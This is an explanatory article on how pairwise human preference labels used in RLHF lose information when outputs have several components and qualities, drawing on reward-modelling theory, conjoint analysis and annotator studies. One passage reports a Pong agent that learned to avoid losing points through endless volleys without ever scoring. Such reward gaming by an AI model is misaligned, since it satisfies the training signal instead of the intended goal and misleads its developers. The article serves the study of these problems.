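# What Pairwise Comparisons Lose When AI Outputs Have Several Parts and Qualities

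## How a choice between two outputs becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for a good result, such as a clear explanation. Most people who read two explanations can still say which one they prefer. Developers therefore show a person, called an annotator, two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. This judgment is called a pairwise comparison, and developers use a large collection of these comparisons for training.

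Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Annotators compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, taking three to five seconds per answer on average. In less than an hour, the researchers also used 900 choices of their own to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula.

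Developers have since applied the same method to chatbots and image generators, and some systems now work in several media at once. *OmniVChat* (2026) describes these "omni models", which handle text, sound and images within one system. In Qwen3-Omni, for example, one module generates text and another generates audio. An output that joins several media is a composite output. An annotator comparing two composite outputs still makes only one choice, which yields an overall label, a single verdict on the whole that doesn't record whether the annotator had one reason or a dozen. Theory, experiments and cost all bear on how much information is lost this way, how much of it many choices can restore, and when it is worth asking annotators for more.

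### From the choice to the trained model

Training usually starts from a model that already answers requests passably because developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this fine-tuning as the first of four stages, followed by collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and reinforcement learning.

To collect preferences, developers sample two outputs from a model for the same request. The outputs differ because sampling involves chance. Each model also has its own habits of phrasing, so Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advises collecting choices on outputs from the model in training or a close relative. The annotator then picks one output. Some interfaces also allow a tie or a graded answer, such as an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers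 generally discard the grades. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains only on the labels "chosen" and "rejected". These labels are relative, so an output can be labeled "chosen" even when both are wrong.

Developers then train a reward model on the human choices so that it learns to score outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, in which developers add a final layer to the fine-tuned language model. This layer produces a single number for each output, however many parts and qualities the output has.

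In the final stage the reward model stands in for the annotator. The policy model, which is the generating model in training, produces outputs; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(output) − β × (distance from the starting model),

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the price of drifting. The distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the policy model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. Without this penalty the policy model could wander off to outputs unlike any that annotators have judged, where the scores mean little. Christiano and colleagues saw a version of the problem when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. A Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without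 ever scoring, and kept up enormously long volleys.

### The formula in the middle

Scores are numbers and choices are not, so something has to connect them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A is chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds for a game between them.

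Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the choices that annotators actually made look likely. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 73% of the time. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training raises the score difference. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training lowers the difference. The less expected choice produces the larger correction, because the gradient on the score difference has a size of 0.73 after B and only 0.27 after A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this procedure is logistic regression on differences in reward.

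The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same prediction and the same loss. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes this point when it sets out the model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the constant added to both scores can even vary from one request to the next, and comparing two answers to the same request still won't reveal it. A high score therefore ranks an output above its rivals for that request but doesn't guarantee that the output is good.

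The size of the gap between two scores represents how predictable the choice is, not how strongly annotators prefer one output. If every annotator found A only slightly better than B and chose it, the fit would keep pushing the two scores apart, because a larger gap always makes a unanimous choice more likely under the model. Real annotators sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random.

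Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It replaces each score in the loss with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the policy model to its probability under the starting model. Reducing the loss directly adjusts the policy model to make chosen outputs more probable relative to rejected ones.

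### Why ask for a comparison at all

Annotators could give each output a mark out of ten, but people don't give such marks reliably. Otherwise, marks would seem to hold more information than a choice between two outputs, because they show the margin as well as the winner.

Annotators use rating scales differently, so one may give a 7 to an output that another gives a 5. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) lists annotators' bias towards one part of the scale, often the middle, among the known faults of rating scales. For *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), Minni, Zhang and colleagues asked eight people to rate from 1 to 5 how well captions matched their images, and one caption received three 1s, three 2s and two 5s. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict rater and a generous one can still agree on which of two captions is better.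 When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, two raters agreed 85% of the time on average, but when they asked for choices directly, agreement rose to 95% for captions of different images and 90% for captions of the same image. Some of that improvement comes from easy questions, since many of the pairs with different images were far apart in quality. Choosing was also only slightly faster than rating, at about 9.5 seconds against 10.2.

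*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger set of experiments that supports the same conclusion. It covers seven tasks on the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numbers and others picked the larger of two. The researchers converted the numbers into choices and compared error rates. For distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and the converted numbers 46%; for the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks. Evidently people do not compare two things by first scoring each in their heads, or the converted numbers would have been as accurate.

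Most of these tasks, such as estimating a circle's area, are simpler than judging an AI's output, though. Only the advertising taglines required participants to judge several named qualities (originality, clarity and relevance), and comparing had a smaller advantage over scoring there than in any of the other six tasks. Participants' choices conflicted 29% of the time when they compared and 31% when they scored. One task is weak evidence, but this one most resembles judging an AI's output.

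Evidence from professional work is also mixed. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal documents that a language model had written to three deliberate levels of quality. Some assessments were comparisons, and others used a rubric, a written list of criteria that the reader checks one by one. Comparisons took a median of 1.92 minutes and favoured the higher-level document 67% of the time. Rubric scoring took 4.73 minutes per document and favoured the higher-level one 54% of the time. But the better documents were also longer. After a follow-up that reversed the lengths, the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Length may be part of quality in legal work, or the lawyers may have used it as a short cut, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

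Annotators agree less often on which output is better when a task involves media other than text. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured agreement of about 73% when annotators chose between text answers to a text question, and between 59% and 63% on tasks that involved images, video or sound.

Comparisons became the usual format because they are quick, need no common scale, and fit a simple formula. Products can also collect them during ordinary use, as when an image generator offers several pictures and the user selects one. Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", and other formats are possible.

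### Components, attributes and segments

There are several ways to divide up an output, and they cut across one another.

A component is a part of the output in one medium: its text, its picture, its sound. An attribute is a quality on which someone can judge it, such as accuracy, relevance or sharpness. Some attributes apply to every medium and some to only one. In their dataset, Ji and colleagues use adherence to the request as a criterion everywhere, and add naturalness of motion for video alone. A segment is a stretch of the output, for example one sentence or a few seconds of video. If the third sentence of an encyclopedia entry has a wrong date, the faulty component is the text, the attribute is accuracy and the segment is that sentence. (Christiano and colleagues use "segment" for the whole clip that an annotator compares with another, which is a different sense.)

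Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output were responsible for the reward given to the whole. It already arose in the robot experiments, where Christiano and colleagues treated a clip's score as the sum of scores for its individual moments and estimated how the total divided by fitting a model over hundreds of clips. Language models have a similar problem because the reward model usually gives only one score, at the end of the response.

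Annotators can do some of this work themselves by giving fine-grained feedback, which identifies the segment, component or attribute that is good or bad. An annotator might mark the sentence with the wrong date, or write a short critique. The annotation guidelines of *Omni-Reward* (2025) instruct people to name the dimensions on which one response beats the other, such as relevance, coherence or visual quality. Lambert says that fine-grained feedback gives a richer signal but is more complicated to collect, and that developers do not often use it extensively.

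### A guide with words, a picture and a voice

Suppose a user asks for a short guide to changing a bicycle tyre, with written steps, a picture and a spoken narration, and the model produces two versions.

| Component | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Better: complete and in order | Worse: one step is missing |
| Picture | Worse: blurred, with the tyre lever hard to make out | Better: sharp, with the lever in the right place |
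| Narration | Better: clear and well paced | Worse: hurried |

The annotator reads, looks at and listens to outputs A and B, then picks A. This adds one entry to the training data, containing the request, A as the chosen output and B as the rejected one.

That entry doesn't record which parts decided the choice. The annotator may have chosen because of the missing step, before playing either narration, or because of the voice, without noticing that a step was missing. The label is the same in both cases, even though the policy model should learn something different from each.

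The entry also leaves out the margin, so it is the same whether the rater strongly or only slightly preferred A. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes formats that offer only "left", "right" or "equal" for this reason, and proposes a sliding scale instead.

The annotator may have seen that B's picture was better but had no way to record it. The label can also make the model's treatment of pictures worse, because the loss falls with any change that raises A's score relative to B's. If blur helps the reward model tell A from B, this pair pushes it toward scoring blurred pictures higher. With DPO, the pair pushes the policy model itself toward A as a whole, including its picture. Correcting the error requires other pairs that push the opposite way, such as two guides with equally good steps and narration, where the annotator picks the one with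 the sharper picture.

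## What theory shows a single choice can carry

Labels on other guides can supply some of the information missing from the label on the two bicycle guides. Other information can't be recovered however many labels a developer collects, because two different situations can lead annotators to make the same choices. Economists, voting theorists and market researchers had worked out much of the mathematics long before chatbots were trained, including how to tell recoverable losses from permanent ones.

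### How much one label holds

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether A or B has the better picture.

Take a simplified version of the guides. Each of the three components is equally likely to be better in A or in B, regardless of the other two. The differences are all the same size, and the annotator picks the guide that wins on at least two components. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns, and it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to specify one of them. The annotator picks A in half of the patterns, so the label carries 1 bit. After a choice of A, four patterns remain:

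| Better steps | Better picture | Better narration |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| A | A | B |
| A | B | A |
| B | A | A |

The bicycle guides are in the third row, but the label fits all four rows equally well. Telling the rows apart would take the 2 bits that the label doesn't carry.

A has the better picture in three of the four rows. Someone who knew only the label, and guessed that the chosen guide had the better picture, would be right with probability 3/4. A blind guess would be right half the time, so this is a modest gain. In bits, the gain is the uncertainty before the label minus the uncertainty after it. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p is

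H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Before the label, the entropy for the picture is H(1/2) = 1 bit. After the label, it is H(3/4) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits. The label therefore provides about 0.19 bits of information about the picture and, by symmetry, the same amount about the steps and about the narration.

Those three amounts add up to 0.57 of the label's 1 bit. The rest concerns how the components combine, and it helps only someone who already knows about some of them. If you know that A has the better steps and B the better narration, you can work out from the label which has the better picture, because the picture must have broken the tie.

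With more components, the label gives even less information about each one. With nine, there are 512 possible patterns, and 256 of them are consistent with the label. If A has the better picture, it wins overall when it is also better on at least four of the other eight components, which happens with probability 163/256, or about 0.64. Since H(0.64) is about 0.95, the label gives only about 0.05 bits about the picture.

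These figures depend on the assumptions. An annotator who looks only at the written steps gives a full bit about the steps and none about the picture. If a model run tends to do well or badly on all components together, the label carries more information about each one than calculated. Mistakes reduce the information. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, half of those answers will be right by luck, so 5% of labels will be wrong and a label will carry about 0.71 bits instead of 1.

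Showing the same pair to more people corrects such mistakes but doesn't recover the missing 2 bits, because every careful annotator who follows the majority rule picks A again. A developer needs choices on other pairs to learn more.

### What many choices restore

With many pairs, a developer can ask how much pictures count in general. Suppose someone has recorded, for thousands of pairs of guides, which one has the better steps, the better picture and the better narration. Write d = +1 for each component that is better in A and d = −1 for each that is better in B, and suppose the components add up:

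log odds of choosing A = w₁ d(steps) + w₂ d(picture) + w₃ d(narration).

The log odds are log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of choosing A. In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference between the two scores. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are unknown.

Suppose the true weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. When A is better on everything, the log odds are 1.75 and annotators choose A 85% of the time. When B has the better picture and A wins on the rest, as with the bicycle guides, the log odds are 0.75 and annotators choose A 68% of the time. These two cases differ only in the picture, so the difference of 1 between their log odds is twice the picture's weight. Logistic regression makes all comparisons of this kind at once. From 1,000 choices spread evenly over the eight patterns, it would estimate each weight with a standard error of about 0.07. Although each label still holds at most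 one bit, all 1,000 help estimate the same three weights.

The regression recovers the weights only up to scale, so the developer learns that steps count twice as much as pictures but not how large either weight is. If all three weights doubled and annotators also became twice as erratic, they would make the same choices at the same rates.

Market researchers have used this approach, called conjoint analysis, since the early 1970s. They show people options that differ in several attributes at once and infer from the choices what each attribute is worth. *Fieldwork-based determination of design priorities for point-of-use drinking water quality sensors* gives the usual formula, in which an option's total value is the sum of the values of its attributes. Researchers often report the results as shares. In the version *Opening the Implicit Leadership Theories’ Black Box* describes, the attributes'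 importances sum to 100%, which suits a method that can recover only relative weights.

*Prioritizing strategies for comprehensive liver cancer control in Asia* used a health policy survey with just twelve questions to estimate the importance of eleven strategies that a national plan might include. Each question divided all eleven strategies between two plans, and respondents picked a plan without having to explain why. Any two strategies appeared in the same plan in six questions and in opposite plans in the other six, which made it possible to estimate the importance of each strategy independently.

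So overall choices can reveal weights that nobody states. AI training data rarely meet the conditions, however.

The liver-cancer researchers decided which strategies went together, whereas a developer usually takes whatever a model produces. If guides with complete steps also tend to have clear narration, the regression has little basis for separating the effects of the two. If they always occur together, the choices determine only the sum of their weights, so weights of 1 and 0.25 fit as well as 0.25 and 1. When outputs have separate parts, a developer could break this link by swapping narrations between guides, provided the narration still matches the steps. Unrecorded attributes cause a related problem, because the regression assigns their influence to whichever recorded attribute accompanies them. The lawyers' comparisons had the same problem, since the better documents were also longer.

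The value of an output also may not equal the sum of the values of its parts. If a missing step makes a guide useless, a sharp picture can't make up for it, so the picture's value depends on the steps. Researchers can test for such interactions. *Treatment preference among patients with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA)* used twelve pairs to estimate the weight of each attribute and a selected few interactions. But the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of attributes, and nine attributes have 36 pairwise interactions.

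Some respondents ignore certain attributes altogether, which researchers call attribute non-attendance. In *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country*, Iles and Rose (2014) studied how this varied with literacy among 623 people choosing between health care providers in rural north India. A pooled regression would average those who ignore an attribute with those who care about it, and the result may describe neither group. Researchers often keep the list of attributes short as a precaution. *What Is the Value of a “Mountain Product” Claim?*, a study of goat's milk yoghurt, cites advice to use no more than six attributes and uses four, though the liver-cancer survey used eleven.

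The hardest condition for AI developers to meet is measuring the attributes. Conjoint analysis starts from a table that lists each option's attributes, whereas a reward model starts from the raw output, and training has to find features in it that predict the choices. Nothing guarantees that any of these features corresponds to an attribute such as "sharp picture".

Which pairs annotators see also matters. According to Pukdee and colleagues, how quickly a reward model learns depends on the margin between the two outputs' scores and on connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that will matter later. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about isolated groups of outputs. If annotators compare poems only with poems, their choices don't establish how a poem's score relates to the score of any other kind of output.

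Pukdee and colleagues tested this on real data by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested every model on the same general-purpose requests from the UltraFeedback dataset. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy. Another dataset, which had the highest connectivity to the test but smaller margins, gave 78.4%, and two datasets that emphasise safety gave 74.0% and 74.8%. The number of labels was the same for each dataset, so the differences in accuracy came from the data's content. However, the correct answers in the test came from another reward model, not from people.

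### A hidden flaw and a near tie look the same

Even with perfect measurements and unlimited labels, the same choice rate can have different explanations. If annotators choose guide A over guide B 52.5% of the time, the guides may be about equally good, or A may be much better because B omits a crucial safety check that few annotators notice.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes both cases with one formula:

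log odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is zero when none of that difference affects the choice, and it grows as more of the difference does. The default η covers influences unrelated to value, such as the order in which the outputs appear. The form of the formula comes from an economic theory in which people put limited effort into gathering information, but Xing uses it as a working model without fully deriving it from that theory.

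If the default is zero, a small difference that annotators easily see, with Δ = 0.1 and β = 1, gives log odds of 0.1. A large difference that they mostly miss, with Δ = 2 and β = 0.05, also gives 0.1, so both produce the 52.5% split. A million labels would estimate that percentage very precisely but would not distinguish the two cases, because the choices depend only on the product βΔ. The Bradley–Terry model has no β, so in both cases it gives the guides almost the same score.

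Low attention also increases the number of labels needed to find out which output is better. Xing derives a minimum number of labels for distinguishing a difference of +δ from one of −δ when β is known and there is no default. For the hidden flaw above, keeping the chance of error to at most 5% takes at least 325 labels. If annotators saw the flaw clearly (β = 1), the minimum would be two.

#### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

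When attention differs between pairs, it can also change the order of the scores. The reason is a consistency condition built into the Bradley–Terry model. Each pair's log odds are a difference between two scores, so the log odds around any loop must cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Xing proves that this test is exact, meaning that some set of scores fits all the choices perfectly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop.

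In this example, three guides, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators find B and C easy to compare, perhaps because they share a layout and their steps line up. A has a different layout, so it is harder to compare with either. The table below gives Xing's numbers for a small positive ε, with ε = 0.4 in the last column.

| Pair | True difference | Attention β | Log odds | Annotators choosing the better guide |
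|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

The majority is right every time. But the log odds from A to B to C and back to A are ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, not zero, so no scores fit exactly and training has to settle for the closest fit. If annotators see each pair equally often, and C's score is fixed at zero, then for small ε the fit minimises

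(r(A) − r(B) − ε)² + (r(A) − ε)² + (r(B) − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2r(A) − r(B) = 2ε and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4ε. The solution is r(A) = 8ε/3 and r(B) = 10ε/3, which puts B above A. With ε = 0.4, an exact fit gives about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so the order is still wrong. B's lopsided win over C raises its score above A's, even though A beat B directly.

The result also depends on which pairs the developer collected. In the same small-ε approximation, A regains first place once annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

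A developer could avoid this error by counting majorities, since A beats both rivals, but this works only when defaults are zero. Xing shows that, without limits on the defaults, any set of values can fit the observed choices. Even with no defaults, values of 100, 1 and 0 for the three guides would fit as well as 2, 1 and 0, given suitable levels of attention. A larger reward model doesn't help, because the choices are the same whichever values are correct.

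#### The loop test on real votes

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 connected models.

Chance alone makes some loops fail to cancel, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. Measured by squared size, the part of the log odds that no scores can represent averaged 2.5% of the total in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in only one in twenty. In the real votes it was 4.2% (p = 0.008). Single scores for the models therefore can't fully account for how people voted.

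The misfit is tiny, however. Using single scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, after a rough correction for noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. Xing acknowledges that uneven attention is only one possible cause, because pooling votes from many people and many kinds of request can produce inconsistent loops by itself.

Even a perfect result on the loop test would not show that the scores are free of bias. If annotators consistently favour a familiar format, each output's score rises or falls by a fixed amount. These amounts cancel around every loop, so the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly even though the scores include the bias. Because the loop test can detect only some distortions, the small misfit in the votes doesn't show that attention problems are small.

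#### Evidence from outside the label

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares three situations in which annotators split 50–50. Everyone may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or everyone may think the outputs are tied while the interface forces a choice. Anonymous labels look identical in all three situations, but other kinds of record can help explain the split.

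Asking each person the same question twice shows whether a group is divided by firm preferences. Two different people disagree half the time in every case, but people with firm preferences give the same answer both times. A "can't decide" button then separates forced ties from random choices. A developer provably needs both additions to tell all the cases apart, assuming that people answer afresh the second time rather than from memory.

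Neither addition would necessarily catch the missing safety check, because an annotator who overlooks it once may overlook it again. Xing proposes recording how long people take to choose. In an existing experiment, 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, since people took an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

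Response times are a useful signal, and annotation software could collect them without extra effort from the annotator. But the angles were plainly visible, so the experiment doesn't test whether response times reveal a flaw that people never noticed. Someone who misses the omitted safety check may choose quickly and confidently.

### When annotators judge by different criteria

Annotators may also judge by different criteria. One picks the guide with the better steps and another picks the one with the better picture, but the data don't include either criterion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, which it defines as anything that affects the choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. Hidden context can arise from how developers assemble their data. In one well-known dataset, some annotators chose the more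 helpful response and others the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the criterion each annotator used.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in this situation, a Bradley–Terry model given unlimited choices between randomly selected pairs ranks outputs by how often they beat the others on average. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Its ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by average value because it counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

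In the table below, each annotator picks one of the three components at random and judges only by that. The numbers are illustrative.

| Guide | Steps | Narration | Picture | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 67% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 33% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 50% |

Guide C is nearly the best on everything and has by far the highest average. But A narrowly beats it on steps and narration, and C's large lead on pictures counts as only one win. The reward model ranks A first, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy model towards guides with excellent text and terrible pictures.

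The same arithmetic applies when an AI must handle different requests in the same way. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, use a table of this form, with three requests in place of the three components and three answering strategies in place of the guides. They assume unlimited, error-free comparisons, but the AI can't always tell which strategy a request needs. They prove that any training method based only on such comparisons will, for some goals, fall short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This worst-case result doesn't measure how badly ordinary training performs.

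*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that no method that uses only better-or-worse labels can always select the model that people would most prefer. A change that improves the response to one request may worsen the response to another, and the labels don't show how much improvement on one would make up for the loss on the other. The paper also tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO training run and found that performance on some of them steadily worsened, as training made trade-offs that nobody had specified.

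Asking annotators to choose the best of three outputs can recover some of the information that pairwise choices lose. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies whether people who like one output also tend to like another. Suppose two guides have diagrams and a third has photographs. Half of annotators prefer diagrams, half prefer photographs, and no one has a favourite between the two guides with diagrams. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if tastes for the three guides were unrelated. But when annotators choose the best of the three, the guide with photographs wins half the time, instead of the third expected if tastes were unrelated. The paper proves, for a standard model with bell-shaped variation in tastes, that pairwise choices can't show how tastes are correlated but best-of-three choices can.

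Another option is to add a few absolute judgments. Some reward models estimate both an average score and a spread of possible scores for each output, so that developers can see where people are likely to disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that pairwise choices cannot determine the scale of these estimates, because doubling every average and every spread changes no choice probability. The proposed solution is to also ask whether an output meets each of two fixed quality standards, one higher than the other, which gives the scale two fixed points.

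### A compromise that overall choices can hide

In the last table, guide C already existed and annotators could judge it. Sometimes the best compromise is an option that nobody has built, and choices between the existing options provide no evidence that it would be popular.

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two programs for a self-driving car. Program A drives for comfort and B for speed, and 60% of people prefer A. A third program, R, switches randomly between them, spending half its time on each. A common assumption is that a mixture wins as often as its components do on average. R would then beat B 55% of the time, halfway between A's 60% against B and B's 50% against itself. By the same reasoning, R would beat A 45% of the time. Under this assumption, no mixture of A and B could beat both.

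In the example, however, a majority prefers R to either A or B. A is too slow and B is too uncomfortable, whereas R is acceptable in both speed and comfort. Anyone who saw only the 60–40 split would have expected R to lose to A.

Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask people to choose separately on each criterion. For any two programs, this gives a list of percentages, such as the share of people who find the first more comfortable and the share who find it faster. Someone must then define which lists are acceptable, for example at least 40% on both. The best program, which the researchers call the Blackwell winner, is the mixture π that minimises

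the largest distance, over all rivals, between π's list of percentages and the acceptable ones.

For each mixture, the method finds the rival against which it does worst, then picks the mixture that comes closest to acceptable in that worst case. It is named after David Blackwell, a mathematician who studied games with several kinds of payoff in the 1950s. With a single criterion and a threshold of 50%, the method gives the usual overall winner, a program or mixture that no rival beats. With several criteria, it can find compromises that no weighted sum would single out, so the weights from a conjoint analysis wouldn't necessarily lead to them.

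#### The driving study

The researchers tried this with five simulated driving programs. In the first phase, 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared all ten pairs. They judged which program was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would rather ride in. Program C, which drove cautiously, won overall and under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried for combining the five criteria, including the weights participants reported.

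The researchers chose two definitions of "acceptable" before collecting any data, and each led to a different mixture of the five programs. The first mixture, R1, was spread over all five. The second, R2, used program E, which tends to overtake other cars, 65% of the time and program C 31% of the time. The definition behind R2 required at least 25% on every criterion and a combined 90 percentage points on low aggression and low crash risk.

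In the second phase, 41 people compared these mixtures with the original programs. R2 beat C with 66% of the overall choices (p = 0.03 in a one-sided test). R1 lost to C by 29% to 71%.

R2 won 66% of the time, which is surprising given its ingredients. E lost to C by 39% to 61% in the first phase, and averaging the results of R2's ingredients against C predicts that R2 would win only about 42% of the time. This supports the claim that people judge a whole drive differently from the average of its parts.

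The evidence is thin, though. Only 41 people took part, and the researchers couldn't ensure that they were the same people as in the first phase. The researchers also had two chances to beat C, and a simple correction for that would raise the p-value to about 0.06. R1's defeat shows how much depends on the definition of "acceptable", which came from the researchers, not the participants. Even if people judge each criterion separately, someone still has to decide which trade-offs to accept.

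Overall choices also showed that R2 was better than C. People easily recognised the compromise once they could watch it drive. The separate judgments helped the researchers find a promising mixture among countless possible ones, which they then tested with ordinary pairwise comparisons.

### Whether a loss matters depends on the goal

Whether any of this is a loss depends on what the developer wants to know. Pukdee and colleagues show that comparison data encode the probability that people choose one output over another, and that fitting the Bradley–Terry model finds the scores that come closest to those probabilities. If the goal is to predict which of two guides people will pick, the overall label measures that directly. It already includes every attribute as the annotators weighted it, along with any interactions between attributes. Separate judgments of steps, picture and narration would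 have to be combined, and a wrong formula could make the prediction worse. Single scores seem able to serve this purpose well, since they lose little accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes.

The same label is of little use to a developer who wants to fix blurred pictures. In the simplified example, it provides only 0.19 bits of information about which picture is better. An accurate answer to "Which picture is better?" would provide a full bit, but asking would take more of the annotator's time. If annotators overlook a missing safety check, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly won't penalize the omission either.

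## What annotators weigh when they give one overall verdict

An overall label can reflect only what the annotator noticed and cared about. Researchers can find out what that was by collecting a second kind of judgment on the same outputs, such as a list of their errors, and checking which errors go with low scores. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected the two kinds of judgment from separate groups of crowdworkers, so that the people giving overall scores had not just read a list of errors to look for. The language models in the study are long out of date, but its main findings are about the annotators.

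### Which errors lower the score

The first experiment used 900 outputs: summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of annotators marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error. The types were harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, overstepping a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request ("inconsistency") and self-contradiction. The other group scored each output from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Like pairwise comparisons, these scores are single verdicts given without reasons.

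The researchers then fitted a regression of this form:

overall score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀.

Each e is 1 if the output has that type of error and 0 if it doesn't. The constant b is the expected score of an output with no errors, and each weight w is the number of points that type of error takes off. The researchers used a variant called the lasso, which penalises the total size of the weights as well as the prediction errors. This penalty sets weak weights to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list of errors that seem to matter.

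Six of the ten types of flaw kept a nonzero weight. Scorers penalized refusal to answer the most, and factual errors and inconsistency much less.

The four zero weights mean little, because those errors were the rarest. If the researchers applied the penalty in its usual form, an error found in 1% of outputs would have had to lower the score by about a full point to receive any weight. So the zero for harmful content doesn't show that people tolerate harm. But rarity can't explain the low weight for factual errors, because the penalty shrinks the weights of rarer errors more, and the crowdworkers marked factual errors in about 6% of outputs and refusals in only about 2%.

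Unreliable marking might partly explain the weak link between factual errors and overall scores. Agreement between markers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, which are harder to check. If some of the marks are wrong, the link will look weaker than it is, even if the scorers cared a great deal about facts.

### Confident wording hides factual errors

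A second experiment tested how well crowdworkers spot factual errors and whether tone affects their judgment. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, and in other cases to use simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 outputs. Separate groups scored the outputs' overall quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex the outputs were. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

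| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude refusals. The assertive outputs had the most factual errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers' count. Inconsistency followed the same pattern. The crowdworkers missed many errors even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

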